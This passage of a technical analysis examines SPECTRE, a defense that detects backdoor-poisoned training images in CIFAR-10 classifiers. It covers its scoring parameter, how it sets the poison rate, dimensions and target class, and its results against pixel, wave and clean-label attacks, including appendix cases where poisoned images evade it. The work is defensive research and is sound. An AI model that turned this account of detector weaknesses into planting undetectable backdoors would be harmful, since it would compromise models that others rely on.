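
| Attack | Poison count | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, ε = 10% | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels, ε = 5% | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels, ε = 1.24% | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

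In every row, α = 4 left the fewest poisoned images or tied for the fewest. At the extremes of α, the squared norm left more than a third of the poisoned images in the three-pixel attack, and the top direction left almost a quarter in the one-pixel attack.

Scoring along the top direction fails on the one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, even though this is the easiest attack to detect by most measures. The spectral signatures defense, which does no whitening, leaves only 29 of these images. Robust whitening followed by scoring along the top direction leaves 118, so adding whitening without changing the score would have made the defense worse here.

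Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the poisoned examples. With that much poison, the whitened representations of the trucks vary a lot along many directions, so the top principal direction reflects that spread as well as the trucks' distance from the deer. It points 35.7 degrees away from the line that joins the two means. This angle can't account for the whole failure, since about 81% of the distance between the means remains along the top direction. The trucks' spread along v probably matters too. If it is wide, some trucks land near the center of the deer on that axis and get low scores, even though they lie far out in other directions. The squared norm counts those other directions, which would explain why it misses only 3 trucks.

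In the three-pixel attack with 62 poisoned images, by contrast, the poisoned representations vary a lot along one direction and fairly little along all the others. There are also so few of them that only the top principal direction separates them from the deer. In the other directions, the clean images vary more than the poisoned ones. The squared norm adds up all the directions, so the others obscure the separation along the top one.

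An attacker can produce excess variance in one direction or in many, and the defender doesn't know in advance which to expect. A score that adjusts its weights to the data is therefore useful in practice. The QUE score spreads its weight over many directions when many have excess variance, and puts most of the extra weight on one direction when only that one does.

### How much depends on α = 4

For α between 2 and 8, the number of poisoned images that survive ranges from 0 to 6 in the one-pixel attack, from 30 to 49 (12% to 20% of the poison) in the two-pixel attack, and from 5 to 8 in the three-pixel attack. These results support a weaker claim than that of Hayase and colleagues, who say the score's performance is not sensitive to the choice of α.

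Even those differences may be partly noise. Hayase and colleagues trained one network per poisoned dataset, and their full results for the same two-pixel attack list 237 images removed, which leaves 13 instead of 30. They don't explain this discrepancy, which is about as large as the gap between α = 4 and α = 8. The comparison therefore can't establish that 4 is better than its neighbors, though it does show that both extremes of α are risky.

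The comparison also counts the poisoned images that survive removal without retraining a network on the remaining data, and the same number of survivors can be harmless in one attack and dangerous in another. Without any defense, the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images succeeded 63% of the time, so the 118 that survive at α = ∞ would probably be enough to implant the backdoor. The two-pixel attack with 62 poisoned images succeeded only 1.7% of the time without a defense, and any α between 2 and 8 leaves fewer than 62. The three-pixel attack with 62 images succeeded only 1% of the time without a defense. The one-pixel attack is therefore the only one of the three where α clearly determines whether the backdoor survives.

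One point in favor of α = 4 is that Dong and colleagues recommended it before SPECTRE. They called it a good rule of thumb after testing the score on three kinds of data: artificial Gaussian points with outliers in several directions, word vectors from a Sherlock Holmes novel mixed with vectors from Wikipedia articles, and CIFAR-10 images, some of which had a "dead" pixel set to a fixed value. The dead pixels resemble a one-pixel trigger, although the researchers scored the raw images instead of a network's representations and whitened them with a fresh sample of clean images. The QUE score beat both simple scores on all three kinds of data over a wide range of α. On the artificial data, the best α fell as the outliers spread over more directions. This fits the SPECTRE comparison, where larger values hurt the one-pixel attack and did no harm in the three-pixel attack. But SPECTRE divides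 by a different number, which makes its α = 4 more aggressive than theirs, so their evidence applies only loosely.

The QUE score is not the best choice for every kind of outlier, either. Dong and colleagues also tested it, without whitening, on a public dataset of internet advertisements. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal point, for which 0.5 is chance. The QUE score reached 0.626, compared with 0.539 for the top direction alone, 0.723 for the plain norm and 0.855 for a method based on distances to the nearest neighbors. The outliers in that dataset are recognizable one by one, so looking for a direction that many of them share helps little.

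There is less evidence from other researchers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used a modified QUE score to detect unusual behavior in two language models. The score had a mean AUROC of 0.936 on one model and 0.791 on the other, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance, which is equivalent to setting α = 0. The modified score also used the unlabeled test data, which the Mahalanobis distance did not, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

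Existing theory doesn't show how to choose α. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) derives a bound on the number of poisoned representations that SPECTRE leaves behind, but the proof covers only α = ∞, where the score is the squared distance along the top direction, and not the setting that SPECTRE uses. With 2.5% poison, unlimited data and no estimation error, the cutoff falls between about 2.1 and 2.5 clean standard deviations from the center. The bound depends on the distance between the clean and poisoned means along v, which is shorter when v is misaligned, as in the one-pixel attack.

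SPECTRE also uses the QUE score, again with α = 4, to choose the number of dimensions k and to identify the target class. Hayase and colleagues report no tests of other α values for either purpose.

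## How are the poison rate, the number of dimensions and the target class set?

SPECTRE needs three settings that depend on the attack: the poison fraction ε, the effective dimension k and the target class. The defender must supply ε, which SPECTRE then uses to choose k and the target class automatically.

### The defender supplies the poison fraction

The original algorithm takes ε as an input, along with the representations, k and α, and does not estimate it. The robust estimator uses ε as the expected share of bad points, and the last step deletes the 1.5εn images with the highest scores. A real defender has no direct way to learn ε, because only the attacker knows how many images are poisoned.

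Hayase and colleagues knew how many examples were poisoned because they had planted the poison themselves, and they set the removal budget to 1.5 times that number. They gave the spectral signatures defense and activation clustering the same budget, so the comparison between the three is fair. But their results show what SPECTRE achieves with the correct poison rate ε, which a real defender would have to guess.

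Later work has handled this in different ways. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), which tests SPECTRE and three other defenses, also sets the budget to 1.5 times the true rate. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, describe ε as an upper bound on the poison rate. In *detection_pretrain.spectre*, the SPECTRE implementation in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, the user sets a percentile and the program marks every image that scores above it as poisoned. Choosing the percentile still requires a guess at ε, because it fixes the share of images to delete.

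Pal and colleagues consider this a serious practical weakness. They argue that a realistic defense should not require the user to set a threshold, because the right one depends on the poison rate, the type of attack and the dataset. They compared 12 existing methods on whether they need trusted clean data or a threshold. SPECTRE needs a threshold but no clean data. Three of the others need clean data but no threshold, and only Pal and colleagues' own method needs neither in the comparison.

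### What a wrong value does

The table shows the consequences for a class with 5,000 clean images, assuming that SPECTRE ranks every poisoned image above every clean one.

| True poison count | Assumed poison count | Images deleted | Poisoned images left | Clean images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 187 | 0 | 62 |
| 125 | 500 | 750 | 0 | 625 |
| 500 | 500 | 750 | 0 | 250 |
| 500 | 125 | 187 | 313 | 0 |
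| 0 | 500 | 750 | 0 | 750 |

Underestimating the number of poisoned images is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the defender assumes 125 and there are 500, at least 313 remain, and the one-pixel attack succeeded 89% of the time with only 250. The safety factor of 1.5 covers an estimate that is up to a third too low. If the estimate is lower than that, some poisoned images remain no matter how good the ranking is. An overestimate removes more clean images, 12.5% of the class in the second row, but doesn't by itself leave poisoned ones behind. A defender who has to guess is therefore safer guessing high, as long as the class has enough images to lose some.

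The robust estimator also uses ε, but the effect is harder to predict. In the version with a proof, the filter tolerates excess variance proportional to ε log²(1/ε), which rises only from 0.34 to 0.53 as ε goes from 2.5% to 10%. A wrong value matters more in the tuned version, where ε also controls how many points each pass discards.

If ε is too high, the tuned filter discards clean points, which shrinks the estimated variance in the directions those points came from. Suppose it discards 7.5% of the points, all from the two ends of a direction that contains no poison. The estimated variance there falls from 1 to about 0.69, so whitening stretches the data in that direction to a variance of about 1.46. In the running example, where the poisoned direction has a variance of 1.88, the QUE score would give this harmless direction a weight of about 8 instead of 1, and clean deer images at its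 ends would move up the ranking.

If ε is too low, the filter may leave some of the trucks in. In the worst case, it removes nothing and returns the ordinary covariance of all the points. In the ablation, the detector missed more than half of the 125 one-pixel trucks when it used that covariance.

Setting ε moderately low probably does little harm to the estimator. Pairing the images can nearly double the contaminated share, but the published procedure still passes the original ε to the filter. SPECTRE therefore gets its good results with an estimator set for about half the contamination it may face.

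For three pixel attacks, with 500, 250 and 125 poisoned images, Hayase and colleagues plotted the share of the poison that SPECTRE removed against the number of images deleted, from 0 to 2εn. The share changes little after the first εn deletions, so any safety factor between 1 and 2 would have removed about as much of the poison in these attacks.

However, the plot varies only the number of deletions. Hayase and colleagues report no test in which the estimator or the search for k uses a wrong ε. The plot also covers only three attacks, all of which SPECTRE handles well, and includes none of the attacks in their appendix where the ranking itself fails.

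Some indirect evidence comes from the spectral signatures defense. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied it to models of source code and found that the poisoning rate can significantly affect how well the defense performs, though existing studies often fix the rate in advance. The paper calls for a method that estimates the rate from the dataset. It suggests, as a rough clue, that the rate may be high if a model's test performance is much better than the published baselines. At low rates the difference is negligible, so this clue doesn't help with the attacks SPECTRE was designed for.

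### Choosing the number of dimensions

No fixed number of dimensions, k, works for every attack. In the GAN attack with 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE needs a k of at most about 55. In the two-pixel attack with 31 poisoned images, the signal is much weaker and SPECTRE needs a k of at least 85.

Hayase and colleagues choose k using the mean QUE score. The defender can't check which k removes the most poison without knowing which images are poisoned. Retraining a network for each k and measuring the attack success rate would take a lot of computation, and it would also require the trigger. For each k up to a maximum, the procedure does the following:

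1. Run SPECTRE with k dimensions and set aside the 1.5εn images it would delete.
2. Compute the covariance Σ′ of the remaining images in those k dimensions.
3. Use Σ′ to whiten all the images, including the ones set aside.
4. Compute the QUE score of every image and take the mean, q.

SPECTRE then uses the k with the largest q. The idea is that if the deleted images were the poison, Σ′ describes only clean data, and the poison stands out when step 3 adds it back.

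The mean score has a simple form. With λⱼ and wⱼ again standing for the variance along principal direction j and its weight, averaging the scores gives

q = tr(QΣ̃)/tr Q = Σⱼ wⱼλⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ,

which is a weighted average of the variances, with most weight on the largest. If SPECTRE deletes images that have nothing in common, Σ′ is close to the covariance of the whole class, every λⱼ is close to 1, and so is q. If it deletes exactly the trucks in the two-dimensional example, the variances are 1.88 and 1 and the weights are 54.6 and 1, so

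q = (54.6 × 1.88 + 1)/55.6 ≈ 1.86.

The same formula shows how q balances a k that is too small against one that is too large. With one poisoned direction of variance 1.88 and k − 1 clean ones,

q ≈ 1 + 0.88 × 54.6/(54.6 + k − 1).

This is about 1.65 at k = 20, 1.42 at k = 60 and 1.31 at k = 100. Once the separating direction is included, each extra clean direction lowers q a little, so the rule tends to choose a k just large enough to include it. If the separating direction only enters at k = 85, q stays near 1 until then, when it jumps to about 1.35. If k is so large that the robust estimator breaks down, q falls further because SPECTRE deletes clean images and leaves poison in Σ′.

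On real data, the scores cover a much wider range. The plotted values of q lie between about 1.2 and 1.6 for the two-pixel attack with 31 poisoned images, while the scale of the plot for the GAN attack with 500 poisoned images runs to 200.

Hayase and colleagues compared the automatic choice of k with two fixed values and with the best k for each attack, which they could find because they knew which images were poisoned.

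| Choice of k | Mean share of poison removed | Lowest share in any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for every attack | 76.5% | 0% |
| 100 for every attack | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Best k for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |
| Automatic choice | 98.2% | 87.1% |

The automatic choice is almost as good as the best possible one, and both fixed values fail badly on at least one attack. Hayase and colleagues don't list the attacks behind these figures. The table must leave out some of the weakest attacks, since their full results include some with 15 or 31 poisoned images where SPECTRE removed none of them.

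The search runs the detector once for each value it tries, so trying every k up to 100 in each of ten classes would take a thousand runs. BackdoorBench runs the filter only at what its documentation calls "squared values" of k and keeps the best one.

### Choosing the target class

SPECTRE uses the same score to identify the target class. It repeats the search for k in every class, records the highest q for each, and picks the class with the highest value. It then deletes images only from that class, using the k found there.

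Hayase and colleagues report that this procedure identified the correct class for all their attacks with a success rate above 33%. They show the scores of all ten classes for two attacks, the GAN attack with 500 poisoned images and the three-pixel attack with 125. In both, the target class scores clearly higher than the other nine at suitable values of k.

This is good evidence for the conditions tested, in which one of ten equally large classes is poisoned, the attack works, and the defender knows ε. The 33% cutoff excludes some attacks that a defender would still worry about, such as the GAN attack with 62 poisoned images, which succeeded 26% of the time.

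An underestimated ε would make the target class harder to recognize. In the two-dimensional example with 500 trucks, q is about 3.9 if SPECTRE deletes all of them. If the defender assumes there are only 125, SPECTRE deletes just the 187 most extreme trucks, the other 313 inflate Σ′, and q falls to about 1.5. The target class's q is then much closer to those of the clean classes.

### The rule names a class even when none is poisoned

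SPECTRE always picks the class with the highest score as the target, even when the dataset is clean. Hayase and colleagues set no minimum for q and report no run on clean data.

Finding a suitable minimum would be difficult, because even a clean class scores above 1. SPECTRE deletes the most extreme points, so the remaining points always vary less than the whole class. In one dimension, deleting the most extreme 3.65% of a clean Gaussian class (187 images out of 5,125) leaves a variance of about 0.81, so q is about 1.24. The effect is smaller when the deletions are spread over many dimensions, but it grows with the number of deletions. A defender therefore can't choose ε by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest q, as SPECTRE does for k, because the largest ε would tend to give the highest q.

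The score also can't distinguish poison from any other group of unusual images. It measures how much variance the deleted images contributed, and a small cluster of odd but genuine photographs could contribute as much as a set of poisoned ones.

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* tests SPECTRE on clean CIFAR-10 data. SPECTRE deleted 1.5% of the training images, or about 750, which is the number it removes when set to expect 500 poisoned images. Clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.6%, a difference that could be chance, since each figure averages only three runs. But all 750 images came from one class, which lost 15% of its data. Accuracy on that class could have fallen by as much as 4 points, since the 0.4-point drop is an average over ten classes, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

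Activation clustering and SCAn, a defense that tests whether the representations of a class form one group or a mixture of two, both deleted nothing from the same clean dataset. Unlike SPECTRE, both can classify a class as clean. But they also deleted nothing when the attacker blended a faint image into 150 pictures as the trigger, while SPECTRE removed 96% of those pictures.

The class with the highest score can also be the wrong one. The same study tested SPECTRE on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes of very unequal size. In three standard attacks that poisoned 0.3% of the training set, SPECTRE removed none of the poison, while the spectral signatures defense, which deletes images from every class, removed 71% to 97.5% of it. In a fourth attack, which used a small patch as the trigger and poisoned 0.5% of the training set, SPECTRE removed all the poison.

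The study doesn't explain why SPECTRE failed, but the most likely reason is that it chose the wrong target class. If it had chosen the right class and ranked the images badly, it would probably have removed a few poisoned images by chance. It also removed only 0.1% of the clean data, although its budget was 0.45% of the training set. That would make sense if the class it chose had too few images to use up the budget.

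Unequal class sizes could cause this mistake. The study sets the budget as a share of the whole training set, so the same number of deletions removes a much larger share of a small class. Deleting the most extreme quarter of a clean Gaussian class in one dimension gives q ≈ 2.7, more than the 1.86 of the poisoned class in the running example. A small clean class could therefore get a higher score than a larger poisoned one. The original algorithm avoids part of this problem by defining the budget as a fraction of each class. On CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size, the two definitions are equivalent.

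### Cleaning every class instead

SPECTRE also assumes that the attacker has only one target class. If an attack has two, SPECTRE cleans at most one and leaves the other backdoor in place. A defender who is unsure which classes are targeted, or how many, could run the detector on every class and delete 1.5εn images from each, as the spectral signatures defense does.

With 125 poisoned images, applying the usual budget to all ten CIFAR-10 classes would remove about 1,875 images. At least 1,750 of them would be clean, which is 3.5% of the clean training set.

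On CIFAR-10, that seems acceptable. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* tests both SPECTRE and the spectral signatures defense on six standard attacks, each with 150 poisoned images. SPECTRE deleted 0.2% of the clean data, and spectral signatures deleted 4.2% to 4.4%. Clean accuracy after retraining was 91.6% or 91.7% with SPECTRE. With spectral signatures, it was between 91.4% and 91.7% in five attacks but 86.1% in the sixth.

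More clean data is lost when there are more classes, because the removal budget applies to each class. On the traffic sign data, the spectral signatures defense deleted 17.8% of the clean data when the poison rate was 0.3%, and about 25% when it was 0.5%. If the defender overestimates ε, the amount of clean data lost grows in proportion, and the smallest classes could lose most of their images.

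## How much better than spectral signatures was it in its authors' tests?

SPECTRE did much better than spectral signatures when the poison consisted of trucks labeled as deer. Hayase and colleagues ran fifteen such attacks with 125 to 500 poisoned images, and SPECTRE cut the attack success rate to 0.4% or less in all of them, while spectral signatures did so in one. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine clean-label attacks. But it failed badly on some attacks that used other pairs of classes, and the paper reports those only in an appendix.

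### How the tests worked

All the tests used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-32, a 32-layer version of a standard image-recognition network. For the pixel attacks, Hayase and colleagues reproduced the setup of Tran and colleagues, including the position and color of the first pixel, and added two pixels of their own. The older defense therefore ran under conditions close to those in which it had succeeded in 2018. However, the eight pairs of classes in the 2018 tests did not include trucks labeled as deer.

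The three defenses differed only in the detector. Hayase and colleagues trained one network on each poisoned dataset, had each detector delete 1.5εn images in total, and trained a new network on the images each detector left. This setup helps the spectral signatures defense a little, because it only had to clean the class that SPECTRE's procedure had identified as the target, while its original version deletes images from all ten classes.

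The setup is less favorable to activation clustering. An oracle picked the group with more poison, but the method could delete only 1.5εn randomly chosen images from that group, not all of it. With 500 one-pixel trucks, half of its 750 deletions hit poison, so about half of the group was poison. If the group contained all 500 trucks, it had about 1,000 members, and deleting all of them would have removed the backdoor along with about 500 deer. The backdoor's 82% success rate after clustering in this case is therefore partly a result of the deletion limit.

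With 125 poisoned trucks, the deletion budget matters much less. Only 11 of the 187 deleted images were poisoned. At that rate, removing all the trucks would have meant deleting about 2,100 images, including 40% of the clean deer.

Hayase and colleagues ran each training and retraining only once. They probably had enough computing time to repeat the runs, since the full set took about 100 GPU-hours, or roughly half a day on their eight-GPU server.

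### Pixels and waves

The table lists the attack success rate for each attack, first without a defense and then after each defense and retraining.

| Attack | Poison count | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
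| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 250 | 88.8% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 0.2% |
| Two pixels | 125 | 10.6% | 13.9% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| One wave | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| One wave | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |
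| One wave | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| Two waves | 500 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 0.1% |
| Two waves | 250 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Two waves | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5% unless the paper notes otherwise, so SPECTRE did not sacrifice it to get these results.

The wave attacks are stronger than the pixel attacks. With 125 poisoned images, a single wave pattern succeeded 91% of the time and a single pixel 63%. Spectral signatures had no measurable effect on the wave attacks at any poison count. After retraining, the success rate was always within 1.3 percentage points of the rate with no defense.

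The spectral signatures defense removed 94% of the 500 poisoned trucks when they all shared one trigger pixel. When each truck had one of two pixels, it missed most of them, and the backdoor still worked 91% of the time. Hayase and colleagues plotted the representations for a two-pixel attack with 500 trucks and found that the poison had split into several clusters, which weakens the signature along any single direction. With three pixels and 500 trucks, none of the top eight principal directions separated the poison from the deer. In both cases, whitening moved the separating directions to the top.

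SPECTRE's deletion counts agree with the attacks' low success rates after retraining. Its *recall*, the share of poisoned images it deletes, was at least 97% in the one-pixel, three-pixel and wave attacks (the ablation lists most of these counts). In the two-pixel attack with 250 poisoned truck images, it deleted 237, or 95%. The remaining 13 were too few to preserve the backdoor, and the attack's success rate after retraining was 0.2%.

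### How noisy the success rates are

In the three-pixel attack with 250 trucks, the attack success rate fell from 90.8% to 36.7% after the spectral signatures defense, even though all 375 images it deleted were genuine deer. The defense cannot have caused the drop, because deleting only clean images raised the poison fraction slightly, from 5% to 5.4%. The networks trained before and after the deletion had nearly the same training data, including all the poison, but the second learned a much weaker backdoor.

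Sampling error in the test set is also too small to explain the drop. If Hayase and colleagues measured success on 1,000 triggered images, as Tran and colleagues did, the sampling error at 36.7% is about 1.5 percentage points. The other 50 or so points have to come from randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images.

Other results show similar jumps. With 125 one-pixel trucks, for example, the attack's success rate rose after the same defense deleted no poison. With 125 two-pixel trucks and no defense, the attack did much worse, for no obvious reason, than with one or three pixels, succeeding 10.6% of the time compared with about 62% for each of the others. After clustering, which could not have added poison, the two-pixel rate tripled to 32.5%.

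Differences between intermediate success rates in this table therefore mean little. With three pixels and 125 trucks, the attack's success rate was 34.8% after spectral signatures and 54.7% after clustering, but this doesn't establish that one defense did better than the other.

The difference between SPECTRE and the baselines is much too large to come from this retraining noise. Excluding the one case that the spectral signatures defense solved, the attack succeeded at least 13.9% of the time on each of the table's 29 networks retrained after an older defense, and at most 0.4% of the time on the 15 retrained after SPECTRE.

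Recall is the steadier measure because it doesn't depend on the second round of training. It also allows a paired comparison, since all three detectors used representations from the same network. But recall does depend on the first round, because a network that happened to learn a weaker backdoor would probably give the detectors a fainter signal. With only one network per dataset, we can't tell how much recall would vary between networks.

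Recall can also mislead readers who ignore how many poisoned images the attack needs. Deleting 95% of the 250 poisoned truck images was enough here, but it might not be enough against an attack that works with a handful of images. It also might not be enough if there were 5,000 poisoned images, because 250 would remain.

### Clean-label attacks

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed how easily a person can spot poisoned images with wrong labels, such as a truck labeled as a deer. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each fit its label. About 20 of the 300 worst-fitting images were poisoned, and many of those had plainly wrong labels. They then asked whether a backdoor could work if every poisoned image looked correctly labeled.

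Stamping a patch on ordinary pictures of the target class mostly failed. Even with 25% of the class poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. A network can recognize a normal deer by its shape and color, so it tends to learn little from the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore made the pictures harder to classify, though they still looked like the target class to a person.

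Hayase and colleagues used the code that Turner and colleagues released to test three versions of this attack: the ℓ₂ and GAN versions from the ablation, and an ℓ∞ version, which limits the change to each pixel value instead of the total change to the image. The GAN version blends a deer partly into another class. All three versions put the trigger patch in all four corners. Hayase and colleagues turned on the random flips and shifts that the released code leaves off by default, to match their other experiments.

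The released code has no retraining step, so they reported only how many poisoned images each defense deleted.

| Version | Poison count | Attack success, no defense | Deleted by spectral signatures | Deleted by clustering | Deleted by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| ℓ₂ | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| ℓ₂ | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| ℓ∞ | 250 | 89.4% | 250 | 245 | 250 |
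| ℓ∞ | 125 | 74.4% | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| ℓ∞ | 62 | 47.2% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| GAN | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| GAN | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |
| GAN | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

SPECTRE deleted all 1,311 poisoned images in these nine attacks. The missing retraining step matters little for SPECTRE, because a network can't learn the backdoor from data with no triggered images. It matters more for the older defenses, since the poisoned images they missed may or may not have been enough to implant the backdoor.

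The gap was largest in the attacks with 62 poisoned images. Even though these images made up only 1.2% of the class, the ℓ₂ attack succeeded 86% of the time. All 93 images that spectral signatures deleted were clean deer, while SPECTRE removed all 62 poisoned images and 31 clean deer. With the same number of poisoned images, the one-pixel attack succeeded only 33% of the time. A defender facing the ℓ₂ attack therefore cannot assume that a few dozen remaining poisoned images are harmless, as they seem to be in the pixel attacks.

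With 250 poisoned images, spectral signatures matched SPECTRE on the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ versions of the attack but deleted only 47 of the 250 GAN images. In the ablation, SPECTRE without whitening deleted 246 of the GAN images. Its advantage on that version must therefore come mostly from projecting to a suitable number of dimensions and scoring along several directions instead of one, rather than from whitening.

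The attacks' success rates without a defense again vary by more than the poison count can explain. The GAN version worked better with 125 poisoned images (68.0%) than with 250 (58.4%), and the ℓ₂ version worked about as well with 62 as with 125.

### Why correct labels don't hide the poison

Clean-label attacks are meant to fool a person who checks images against their labels. SPECTRE looks only at how the network represents the images, and the poisoned ones can still stand out clearly there.

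This is because training adjusts a network more in response to examples it gets wrong, so images that are hard to classify strongly influence what it learns. If the patch is the easiest feature that explains their label, the network learns to rely on it. An ordinary deer activates the features for antlers, fur and grass, while an altered deer activates those more weakly and the patch feature strongly. The altered images then share a direction in the representation that clean images lack, so Tran and colleagues' explanation of why mislabeled images stand out applies here too.

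The weakness of the attack with unaltered pictures supports this account. The network has no reason to learn a patch on a normal deer, so there is no backdoor and probably not much of a signature. The alteration that makes the backdoor work also makes the network treat the poisoned images differently. This explains why a correct label gives no protection by itself, though it doesn't prove that every working backdoor leaves a visible signature.

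Hayase and colleagues' deletion counts also fit the explanation. Robust whitening separated all the altered deer images in all three versions, although the versions changed the images by quite different methods and shared only the patch.

### The smallest attacks

In attacks that used 15 poisoned images, SPECTRE deleted none of them. Those attacks failed anyway, so the only harm was the loss of about 22 clean images, less than half a percent of the class.

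It makes sense that detection and the backdoor fade together, because a network that has barely learned the trigger barely separates the triggered images from the rest, and a faint separation in 15 images adds almost nothing to the variance of 5,000 others. Detection can still work after the backdoor fails, though. SPECTRE found 57 of the 62 images in the three-pixel attack, which succeeded only 1% of the time. It would be more dangerous for a defender if an attack still worked after its signature became too faint to find, but the truck-to-deer tests contain no example of this.

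These tests don't locate the crossover precisely because the number of poisoned images roughly halves at each step, from 500 down to 15. They are least informative about attacks that need only 20 or 30 images.

### Other pairs of classes

According to the published abstract, SPECTRE can "completely remove backdoors whenever the benchmark backdoor attacks are successful". The conclusion describes the defense as successful in all the regimes the authors tested. Both statements fit the two tables above, but every attack in those tables targets the deer class, and every mislabeled image is a truck.

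Appendix C of the paper varies the source class and the target class, and its results contradict the abstract. Three cases stand out, all using the three-pixel attack:

- With 500 airplanes labeled as trucks, the attack success rate after SPECTRE and retraining was still 57.6%.
- With 125 dogs labeled as cats, SPECTRE deleted one poisoned image, and the success rate was 66.8%.
- With 125 deer labeled as automobiles, SPECTRE deleted none, and the success rate was 34.6%.

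Single retraining runs are so noisy that the success rates could easily have come out 20 points higher or lower. The deletion counts are more reliable. Deleting 187 images at random from a class of 5,125 would catch four or five poisoned ones on average, so SPECTRE did no better than chance in the dog and deer cases.

SPECTRE removes images from only one class, and all the poisoned dogs were labeled "cat". Since it deleted one of them, it must have examined the right class but ranked the images badly. It deleted none of the poisoned deer, so it may have ranked those images badly too, or it may have searched the wrong class.

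Hayase and colleagues attribute the detector's failures to the choice of k. If k is too small, the detector can lose the direction that separates a weak signature, and if it is too large, heavy-tailed clean data can distort the covariance estimate. The detector can fail when no value of k avoids both problems. The researchers expect weak signatures when the trigger has several parts and there are few poisoned examples, as in the dog and deer cases.

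It describes the airplane case less well. There the attacker planted 500 images, four times as many. In the truck-to-deer version of the same attack, SPECTRE deleted 490 of the 500. Both versions used the same number of pixels and poisoned images, so the difference must come from the classes or from chance in training the first network.

Tests of the older defense also suggest that the classes matter. Tran and colleagues measured the top singular value of the representations, which grows with the spread along the top principal direction, before and after adding poison to a class. Poisoned airplanes labeled as birds raised it by 35%, and poisoned cars labeled as cats raised it by 85%. The two attacks used different pixels and different classes, so their effects can't be separated. Still, the results show that the strength of a signature can vary a good deal between attacks of the same general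 type.

Similarity between the classes can't fully explain the results, because airplanes look little like trucks, and deer look little like automobiles. It may help explain the result for dogs and cats, which CIFAR-10 networks often confuse. The network's representations of clean cats probably already spread toward those of dogs, which could make the poisoned dogs hard to detect.

The automatic choice of k does not seem to have been tested on the attacks where SPECTRE failed. Hayase and colleagues report that it removed at least 87.1% of the poison in every attack they used to evaluate it, so those attacks can't have included one where SPECTRE removed only one of 125 poisoned images. It is therefore unclear whether another k would have found the poison. If so, the weakness is in the selection rule; otherwise it is in the representation, and no adjustment to this detector could fix it.

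A defender, who cannot measure the attack success rate without the trigger, would have had no warning in any of the three cases.

Appendix C also probably contains a copying error. It lists identical attack success rates without a defense for automobiles labeled as horses and for birds labeled as dogs. Separate networks trained on different poisoned images would be very unlikely to match exactly, especially since the other results vary so much from run to run. At least one set of figures is probably wrong, so the reduction in attack success for that pair is unknown. The error does not necessarily affect the number of poisoned images that SPECTRE deleted.

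## When can whitening separate poisoned examples, and when must it fail?

With three trigger pixels and 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE deleted 122 of the trucks labeled as deer but only one of the dogs labeled as cats. The SPECTRE paper has no theory that predicts either result. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) provides part of such a theory. It is another version of *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training*, which contains the bound for scoring along the top direction alone. Two of the 2022 paper's four authors also co-wrote the SPECTRE paper.

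### The guarantee

The theorem describes the class that the attacker targets and makes three assumptions about it:

- The clean representations come from a single Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c.
- The poisoned representations come from a second Gaussian, with mean μ_p and covariance Σ_p, and make up a share p of the class.
- After whitening with Σ_c, the variance of the poison is at most ξ in every direction, where ξ is less than 1. The poison must therefore be more tightly packed than the clean data.

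Let δ be the distance between the two means after whitening, so that it counts clean standard deviations:

δ = ‖Σ_c^(−1/2)(μ_p − μ_c)‖.

For any exponent m there are constants c and c′ such that, if p is small enough, the class is large enough and

δ ≥ c·√(log(1/p) + ξ),

then with probability 9/10 the poisoned share left after filtering is at most c′pᵐ. With m = 3 and 2.5% poison, p³ is about 0.0016%, or less than a tenth of an image in a class of 5,000. The theorem doesn't give values for c and c′, so it can't tell a defender whether a particular attack is far enough out.

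The condition does show how the required distance changes with the amount of poison. When the number of poisoned images in a class of 5,000 falls from 500 to 31, √log(1/p) grows by about half, while the corresponding condition for the spectral signatures defense requires four times the distance.

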